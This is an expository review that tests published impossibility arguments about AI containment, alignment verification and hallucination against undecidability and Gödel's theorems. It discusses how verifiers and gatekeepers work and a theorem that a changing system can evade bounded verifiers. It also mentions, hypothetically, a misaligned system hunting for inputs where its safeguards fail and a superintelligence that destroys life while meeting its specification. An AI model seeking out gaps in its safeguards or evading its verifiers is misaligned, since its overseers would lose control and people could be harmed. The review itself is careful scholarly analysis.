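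An AI system that modifies itself might be safe today and unsafe after its next update. Gumbau Mezquita represents this with an update rule, an algorithm that turns the text of each program into the text of its next version. He considers rules that make at least one safe program unsafe, and for which the function the new version computes depends only on the function the old version computes. He also assumes that a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe and remains unsafe after the update. He proves that, for every rule of this kind, no algorithm can decide for all programs whether a program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The proof, which applies Rice's theorem to this property, is correct.

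He then draws two further conclusions that do not follow from the theorem. The first is that if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be. The second is that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be certified as safe from then on. The theorem covers programs whose present safety is unknown, and the difficulty may lie entirely in determining whether they are safe now. In his own example, "safe" means halting on every input, and the update makes a program run forever on every input except 0. The next version is never safe, so an algorithm can correctly answer "no" for every program known to be safe.

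Another rule refutes both conclusions. Let "safe" mean returning an even number on input 0. Whatever its input, the new version runs the old version on input 0 and returns the result plus 2, unless the result was 0, in which case it returns 1. This rule satisfies all the conditions of the theorem. If the present version is safe, we can run it on input 0 to find out whether the next one will be safe, which it will be unless the result is 0. A program that always returns 2 has successors that return 4, 6, 8 and so on, so the output changes with every version, and we know that every version is safe.

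The first conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose "safe" means returning 0 on input 0, and the new version runs the old one on input 1, then returns 0. The new version is safe exactly when the old one halts on input 1, and no algorithm can decide this for every old version, even if all of them are known to be safe.

Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem no longer applies if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. Designers could also install a gatekeeper that accepts a new version only after checking a proof that it is safe. If the first version is safe, the proof checker is sound, and no update can bypass or alter the gatekeeper, then every later version is safe. This contradicts his claim that a series of separate certificates never guarantees lasting safety.

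He also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because each supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and so needs a supervisor of its own. But a gatekeeper that only checks proofs doesn't have to be general or modify itself. His last main theorem, that a changing system can evade every bounded verifier, covers only verifiers that judge a system by its behaviour on finitely many inputs. It is a sound warning about testing, but an argument from a program's text can cover infinitely many inputs. In his conclusion he accepts that no universal theorem can establish in advance whether a particular deployed system will fail.

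### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that AI alignment is impossible for five independent mathematical reasons. The main result about checking concerns the time needed to determine whether a policy is perfectly safe. A policy is a function from inputs to outputs, and it is perfectly safe if it never produces a harmful output. Given any logical formula, Yao constructs a policy that is safe on exactly the inputs that make the formula true, so the policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true. Checking whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so if P and NP are different, no polynomial-time algorithm can check every policy. Some of these policies are still trivial to check, such as the one built from "*a* or not *a*".

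Yao extends the result to policies that may fail occasionally, and claims that a limit of one failure in a billion is still intractable to verify for any sufficiently complex system. The proof supports the opposite, because it covers only failure rates below 2^−*m*, where *m* is the number of input bits, and this threshold falls as systems become more complex. The threshold is above one in a billion only if *m* is at most 29. Such a system has at most about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. For larger systems, about 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would give 99% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, provided the tests resemble the inputs the system will receive.

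Another of the five reasons is that safe policies supposedly have measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen network parameters have no chance of producing one. The proof defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters. But if a network's margin is larger than required, continuity means that all networks with close enough parameters are also safe, and together they have a measure above zero. For example, suppose a network computes *wx* + *b* for inputs *x* between 0 and 1, and outputs above 1 are harmful. Every choice of *w* and *b* between 0 and 0.4 is safe, because the output never exceeds 0.8. In Yao's own experiment, about 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

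Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques there is a policy that none of them can align. This is false, because a technique can discard whatever policy it receives and substitute a harmless one. Such a technique is useless in practice, but it always produces a safe policy. In the attempted diagonal argument, Yao examines what each technique does to a policy that is already safe, rather than to the policy that is supposed to defeat that technique.

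Yao defends the focus on worst cases by pointing out that a capable, misaligned system would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to demand a guarantee that covers every input to a given system, but no reason to demand a checker that works for every system.

### Claims that misalignment is inevitable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has influenced much of this literature. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his advice never to let an AI out of confinement, and Gumbau Mezquita credits him with introducing the term "unverifiability". In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) states that the AI control problem is not solvable. He analyses only what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. He accepts that people can verify and fully control a program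 that plays tic-tac-toe.

Yampolskiy reasons correctly that a solution to the hardest case would also handle the easier ones, but an impossibility proof for the hardest case would not carry over to them. Even within the hardest case, a proof that no single method controls every self-improving system would leave open the possibility that each system can be controlled by some method. He himself quotes a warning from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute.

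Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further and claim to prove from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. They recommend letting diverse AI agents keep one another in check. If predicting the behaviour of agents is equivalent to the halting problem, no algorithm can predict every agent. It does not follow that any agent is misaligned, since a system can behave perfectly even if nobody can verify that it does. Their experiments, in which language models debated ten ethical topics, measure how easily the models change their opinions and do not test the mathematical claim.

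### What the proofs support

The following table gives the strongest statement that each proof supports, with terms such as "harm" and "aligned" given exact definitions.

| Source | Published claim | What the proof supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Superintelligence cannot be contained. | No algorithm can decide in advance, for every program and input, whether the run will do harm. |
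| Melo and colleagues | Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of alignment. | If a system always halts and has finitely many possible inputs, a finite check decides whether it is aligned. A filter can make any system that always halts aligned. |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Only narrow AI can be certified safe forever. | For certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update will change its safety status. |
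| Yao | Verifying that a powerful AI is safe is intractable. | If P and NP are different, no polynomial-time algorithm can check every policy for perfect safety. |
| Großmann | Alignment is not solvable. | No general procedure can certify every sufficiently expressive system. |

### Deciding what counts as harm

The proofs all assume that harmful or acceptable behavior has already been specified, which nobody knows how to do. HaltHarm contains a ready-made instruction to harm humans, and Melo and colleagues start with a function that recognizes acceptable outputs. They call defining this function the main difficulty in applying their filter. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state exactly, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials, before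 attempting one like "don't drive humanity extinct".

Großmann separates three difficulties in specifying what an AI should do. People disagree about which values it should follow. Even when they agree, it may be hard to find out what they want and what the consequences of an action would be. Their values also change over time, partly because of the AI systems they use. In his example, an AI helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work seems harmless, but the same knowledge would become dangerous if a new pathogen that relies on a similar interaction later emerged.

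These difficulties would remain even if every question about programs were decidable. A superintelligence might predict an action's consequences far better than people can, but that would not settle disagreements about which consequences are acceptable. Verification also can't correct a badly chosen goal. Alfonseca and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence told to maximize happiness destroys all life on Earth and runs fast simulations of happy thoughts instead. A verifier could correctly prove that this system meets its specification.

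## Testing the claim that undecidability caps what a superintelligence can work out

Some arguments, such as Raye's, concern what a superintelligence could work out, whereas arguments about containment concern what people can establish about it. A superintelligence would be a computer program, so the halting theorem and Gödel's theorems apply to it. Some writers conclude that there must be questions it can't answer, perhaps including some that people can.

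### Turing's reply to the mathematical objection

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed an early version of this argument as the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines. He imagined an interrogator asking a machine, A, yes-or-no questions. In some of them, the interrogator describes another machine and asks whether it will ever answer "yes" to anything. Turing pointed out that if the described machine has a certain simple relation to A, A will answer wrongly or never answer.

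One such machine, M, responds to any input by sending A the question "Will M ever answer 'yes'?" M then answers the opposite of whatever A replies, so either reply would be false. If A never replies, M never answers, so the correct reply is "no". An interrogator who knows that A is never wrong can work out that A won't reply, and therefore that M will never answer "yes".

People who raised the objection thought it revealed a limitation of machines that human minds do not share. Turing replied that they had only asserted, without proof, that human minds are free of it. He admitted that we feel superior when a machine answers wrongly, but thought we give too many wrong answers ourselves to attach much importance to that feeling. The interrogator has also beaten only one machine, A, and another could answer the question about M correctly.

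### Lucas and Penrose on human insight

J. R. Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that Gödel's theorem separates people from machines. Suppose a machine could prove everything a certain mathematician can. The statements it proves make up a formal theory, *T*. Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "*T* does not prove this statement". If *T* is consistent, it doesn't prove the statement, which is therefore true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true, but the machine cannot prove it. So she is not that machine, and the same argument applies to any other machine.

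The mathematician has shown only that the statement is true *if* *T* is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To drop the "if", she has to know that *T* is consistent. She may have good reasons to believe this about Peano arithmetic, but *T* is supposed to contain everything she could prove, so she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, describe this as a core objection to the argument, since people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical system for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

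She would also need to know which theory describes her, because she can't construct the statement without it.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 without using mathematics. Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. This doesn't show that everyone else is better at reasoning than Lucas.

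### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower result, and make clear that they are not trying to separate people from all machines. They consider AI systems that can reply "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
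- A system is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

According to their theorem, no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level. The proof for a system A that always stops uses this program:

```
program G:
    run A on the text of G
    if A answers "always halts" then
        loop forever
    else
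        stop
```

If A answers "always halts", G loops and the answer is false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so G halts. People who trust A can use this argument as a short proof that G always halts, but A can only reply "don't know".

If A might run forever on G, then G might too, so Panigrahy and Sharan give a second version of the program. It takes a program *P* and a trace, a step-by-step record of a run of A. If the trace is not a genuine record of A answering that *P* always halts, the program returns 0. Otherwise, it runs *P* on *P*'s own text and the trace, and returns the result with "Not" in front.

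If A is accurate, *P* halts whenever such a trace exists, so this program always halts. But suppose A gave that answer about the program itself. Given its own text and the trace of that answer, the program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, and no finite text can satisfy that condition. The program would call itself forever, so A's answer would be false.

This version also covers systems that make random choices, because any answer they have a nonzero chance of giving has a trace. The paper's claim that A can never give this answer is too strong, because it doesn't assume that A is accurate. A system that replied "always halts" to every question would give this answer and be wrong. The theorem does assume accuracy, so this error doesn't affect it.

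### How trust gives people the answer

G contains A, so the hard question depends on the system, as it did with Q and D. The people who answer it have one extra premise, that A is accurate, but no special insight into programs.

Panigrahy and Sharan define trust as an assumption, and accept that it may be mistaken or rest on incomplete tests. A person's "provably correct solution" is therefore only as reliable as the reasons for trusting the system, and the same is true of an outsider's verdict on D.

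A system that writes proofs could also prove that *if* A is accurate, G always halts. But A cannot correctly answer "always halts" without the "if", because that answer would make G loop. This restriction exists because G contains A, and it would apply however intelligent A was.

Two systems can each answer the question that the other cannot answer. Suppose A replies "always halts" about the program built from B and "don't know" to everything else, while B does the same for the program built from A. Kleene's recursion theorem lets each contain a description of the other. Each replies "don't know" about its own program, so both programs halt and both systems are accurate. Neither system is more capable than the other in any interesting sense.

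The definition of "human-level" is also stricter than it sounds, because a system must match people on every instance, including instances built from the system itself. The theorem applies to anything whose answers a program can produce. If a careful person was accurate, her colleagues trusted her, and a program could reproduce her answers, then her colleagues could solve an instance that she could not, so she would not be human-level either.

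Developers could train a new system to answer G, much as an extra line repaired S for D. Panigrahy and Sharan say this only pushes the problem one step further. That is true if the goal is a system that faces no such question, but each particular question still gets an answer.

The theorem establishes that anyone who knows a system is accurate can construct a specific question on which it must abstain, and can answer that question in a few lines. So no system that its users know to be accurate can match them on every question about programs. Under some further conditions, Panigrahy and Sharan prove the same for checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and for planning puzzles whose moves are the steps of a program.

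They also prove a version with a time limit, which resembles Pérez-Acle's budget theorem. For any *T*, there is a network of *T* points, described by a short program, in which one point cannot be reached from another. People who trust the system can prove this with an argument whose length doesn't grow with *T*, but the system must output "don't know" unless it runs for almost *T* steps.

Allowing some errors does not remove the limit. Panigrahy and Sharan consider randomized systems that only have to be roughly calibrated. If such a system has any chance of replying "halts", that chance must be within 0.25 of the program's actual chance of halting. They build a program that repeatedly asks the system about the program itself, loops forever if it finds that the chance of a "halts" reply is above one half, and stops if it finds that the chance is below. They show that this program stops with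 a probability of at least 99%, although the system never replies "halts". They add that the system always abstains, which doesn't quite follow, because their definition lets it reply "does not halt" about a quarter of the time.

### Hallucination and the option of not answering

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, and several papers argue from undecidability that no model can avoid them. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) infers from Gödel's theorem and the halting problem that the truth of some propositions can never be determined, "inevitably leading to hallucinations". But a model that can't determine whether a proposition is true can say that it doesn't know. The halting theorem guarantees that every model will fail on some questions, but a model can fail by not answering instead of answering falsely.

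*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that every language model is wrong about infinitely many halting questions, if a model must output 1 or 0 for every program and input. The proof uses a table of exceptions, as Pérez-Acle's did for safe programs. It is correct, but it doesn't cover models that can answer "I don't know". For example, a model could run each program for 1,000 steps, answer "halts" if the program stops and otherwise reply "I don't know". This model would never give a false answer, and a better one could also recognize repeating loops.

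*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) says that a model facing the halting problem must "guess or refuse", and counts both as hallucination. It measures error here as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A model that always replies "I don't know" assigns the correct answer a probability of 0, so its error is infinite, the same as for a model that confidently states the opposite of the truth.

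They also propose getting around this limit by letting the model look up documents. They treat the search tool as an oracle, an imaginary device that always returns the right answer. But a real search tool is another algorithm working on a finite collection of documents, so a model that uses one still can't decide halting.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier argument that models cannot detect their own hallucinations because detecting them reduces to the halting problem. As worded, this does not show that detection is undecidable, since even very easy problems reduce to the halting problem. Reducing the halting problem to hallucination detection would rule out a perfect detector, but a model could still withhold every statement it had not confirmed.

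### A truth built to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different kind of diagonal argument. They treat a model as a program that always returns an output, and the truth as a function *f* that gives the one correct output for each input. They list models *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂, … and inputs *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, and define *f*(*s*ᵢ) as some output other than *h*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ), so each model is wrong on at least one input. To make every model wrong on infinitely many inputs, they instead choose *f*(*s*ᵢ) to differ from the outputs of all the models *h*₀ to *h*ᵢ on *s*ᵢ.

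This function need not have anything to do with facts. Suppose the input *s*₇ is "What is 5 + 7?" and the model *h*₇ answers "12". Then *f* must give some other output, so the model counts as hallucinating. The construction proves that no training method can learn every computable function from examples, but it does not show that any model is wrong about a real question.

The function *f* is also computable, so a program that computes it is a model by the paper's definition. That model isn't on the list, but it never hallucinates when *f* is the truth.

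Xu and colleagues concede that a model never hallucinates if it never answers. They add that any model that answers some questions outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world", meaning for some choice of *f*. They also note that their theorem doesn't apply if the model can learn about *f* in other ways, such as from a database.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger statement. It fixes one rule for which outputs are acceptable before considering any model, and shows that every model breaks this rule on infinitely many inputs, so no algorithm can pick an acceptable output for every input. The rule must also reject "I don't know" on infinitely many inputs, because otherwise a model that always gave that reply would make only finitely many errors. Different models may still fail on different inputs, so the result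 doesn't identify a question that every model gets wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers can avoid hallucinating by replying "I don't know" to everything else. The paper argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are trained solely to match the distribution of text.

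"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and getting three different wrong dates. These errors have nothing to do with undecidability, since a table with one entry would have been enough to answer correctly. The paper explains such errors statistically. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

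Further training could teach a model to abstain, but nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher. They propose telling models the penalty for wrong answers in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

### Predicting one's own limits

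Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines incompleteness with chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Turing's example in 1950 was that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Ganguly writes the time for which a prediction stays useful as

*T* = (1/*λ*) · ln(*δ*/(*Cε*))

where *ε* is the uncertainty in the initial measurement, *δ* is the largest acceptable error, *λ* is the rate at which errors grow, and *C* is a constant. He argues that a consistent reasoner cannot compute its own prediction horizon for "arbitrary deterministic environments". His conclusion is about reasoners in general, and suggests that the result may help to explain why long reasoning and self-verification "inevitably degrade, even for highly capable systems".

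The conclusion omits the word "arbitrary", and a reasoner can easily compute its horizon in some chaotic environments. For example, one chaotic system doubles a number at each step and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so the error also doubles at each step. If the error starts at 2⁻⁵⁰ and the tolerance is 2⁻¹⁰, a prediction stays within the tolerance until step 40.

The proof also has a gap: Ganguly writes that the question "relates to" the halting problem but gives no reduction from halting. His formula also suggests that the search is finite. If errors grow at least as fast as he assumes and the reasoner knows the constants, the reasoner never has to look beyond step *T*.

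Chaos does limit what a superintelligence can predict. In the doubling example, predicting one more step requires measuring the initial state to one more binary digit, and no amount of thinking can supply that digit. But this limit comes from missing information, so it would affect even a reasoner that could decide the halting problem.

Ganguly suggests that language models lose accuracy over long chains of reasoning for a similar reason, but calls this interpretation "illustrative rather than empirical". Turing noted that small errors don't grow this way in digital computers, which move between clearly separate states. A proof checker can confirm each step exactly, as it did for the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

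### Adding axioms

A reasoner can extend the theory it starts with. For example, it might start with Peano arithmetic, come to trust it, and add an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic could not prove. It can then add an axiom that the new theory is consistent, and so on. An ordinary program can carry out each of these steps.

If a fixed rule generates all the new axioms, a single algorithm can list everything the reasoner will ever prove, so Gödel's theorem applies to the whole series. To go further, the reasoner needs an axiom the rule does not supply. It might get one from an experiment, from another reasoner, or from noticing that a proposed axiom has many consequences it can check.

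Mathematicians do something similar when they adopt new axioms of set theory, and a machine would run the same risk of choosing a false axiom, such as "Z halts".

### Guesses that settle without a signal

A reasoner can also do more than a decision procedure can if it is allowed to revise its answers. E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each studied this idea in 1965 papers. One method for guessing whether a program halts starts with the guess "runs forever", runs the program, and changes the guess to "halts" if the program stops. The method changes its guess at most once and always settles on the correct one. It isn't a decision procedure, because it never indicates that a guess of "runs forever" is final.

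The busy beaver function is a practical example of this. The longest halting run found so far is a lower bound for S(*n*), and a systematic search would eventually reach the true value. The five-state record from 1989 was the true value, but nobody knew that until the busy beaver collaboration proved it. The current six-state record may also be the true value.

The same method works for safety. A monitor that labels each program safe until the program issues a forbidden command will eventually label every program correctly, but that is little help to someone who has to decide today whether to run one.

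In 1950 Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", caused by hardware faults, from "errors of conclusion". He expected a machine that reasoned from experience to make some errors of conclusion. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a machine, but it has to be able to withdraw its earlier statements.

Revisable guesses have limits of their own. Suppose someone proposes a program that makes an endless series of guesses about whether any given program halts on every input. Then we can write:

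```
program W(n):
    for t = n, n + 1, n + 2, ...:
        if guess number t about W is "no" then
            stop
```

If the guesses about W settle on "yes", then W runs forever for some large enough *n*, so the correct answer is "no". If they settle on "no", W stops for every *n*, so the correct answer is "yes". The only other possibility is that they never settle, so no method of guessing ends up right about every program.

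### Four-dimensional spaces

A four-dimensional manifold is a space that looks like ordinary four-dimensional space around each point, much as the Earth's surface looks flat from close up. In 1958 Andrei Markov proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of such manifolds, whether they are equivalent. His proof uses letters and relators like those in Wagner and Magyarik's cipher. From any list of relators, one can build a manifold whose loops obey the same rules as the words. If every word is equivalent to the empty word, every loop can shrink to a point and the manifold is equivalent to a standard one. Otherwise, some loop cannot shrink and the manifold is not equivalent to the standard one. No algorithm can tell, for every list of relators, whether the resulting manifold is equivalent to the standard one.

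The undecidability result doesn't put every question about the equivalence of four-dimensional spaces beyond computers, though someone could easily read it that way. In December 2026 an OpenAI model answered one of the most famous of these questions by disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) explains the conjecture. Two spaces are homeomorphic if their points can be matched continuously in both directions, and diffeomorphic if the match can also be smooth, with no corners or creases. The question is whether every smooth four-dimensional space that is homeomorphic to the four-dimensional sphere is also diffeomorphic to it. Michael Freedman settled the purely continuous version in 1982.

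One exotic sphere, homeomorphic to the ordinary sphere but not diffeomorphic to it, is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that OpenAI's six papers, dated December 4, describe infinitely many, and that Lean accepted the central theorem. Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) describes two routes to the result. One uses lasagna modules, algebraic objects that Morrison helped to define. The other, which has the Lean proof, uses monopoles, a tool from mathematical physics.

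Markov's theorem rules out a general procedure for all pairs of manifolds, but refuting the conjecture took only one example. The theorem's proof also depends on loops that may or may not shrink to a point. Every loop in an exotic sphere can shrink, because an exotic sphere is homeomorphic to the ordinary sphere. Markov's construction therefore doesn't show that exotic spheres are hard to recognize, even as a class.

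The proof also had to show that two smooth manifolds differ, which no search can do. If two manifolds are equivalent, a systematic search will eventually find a series of standard moves that turns one into the other. Showing that they differ takes an invariant, a quantity that none of the moves can change and that has a different value for each manifold. Markov's 1958 theorem implies that no computable invariant distinguishes every pair of manifolds that differ. It does not prevent one from distinguishing a particular pair, and doing so leaves the general problem undecidable.

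### The limits that do bind a computable reasoner

The following limits apply to any reasoner that is a single fixed program and receives nothing but the question, including a superintelligence.

| If the reasoner… | then… |
|---|---|
| always answers "yes" or "no" to halting questions | it is wrong about infinitely many of them. |
| always stops and is never wrong about halting, but may reply "don't know" | it replies "don't know" about infinitely many programs that halt and infinitely many that don't. |
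| is never wrong about halting and may take unlimited time | it fails to confirm infinitely many programs that never halt, and an algorithm can construct one of them from the reasoner's text. |
| proves only what follows from a consistent list of axioms that an algorithm can generate and that includes enough arithmetic | it cannot prove that those axioms are consistent. |
| always answers correctly whether a program halts within *T* steps | it takes time at least roughly proportional to *T* on some program whose text barely grows with *T*. |
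| makes endlessly revisable guesses about whether programs halt on every input | for some program, its guesses never settle on the right answer. |

Tossing coins does not get a machine round the limit on confirming that programs never halt. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that if a coin-tossing machine has any chance above zero of listing exactly the members of some set, an ordinary program can list them too. No ordinary program can list exactly the programs that never halt.

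Learning from the outside world could help a reasoner overcome the limits of undecidability only if the world supplies information that no algorithm could generate. Ten correct bits are enough to determine which of 1,000 programs halt, so a reasoner with a reliable source of such bits could decide halting in general. Nobody knows of a physical process that provides such bits reliably. If an algorithm could generate everything a reasoner ever receives, we can treat the reasoner and its surroundings as one program, and the limits apply to everything the reasoner ever works out.
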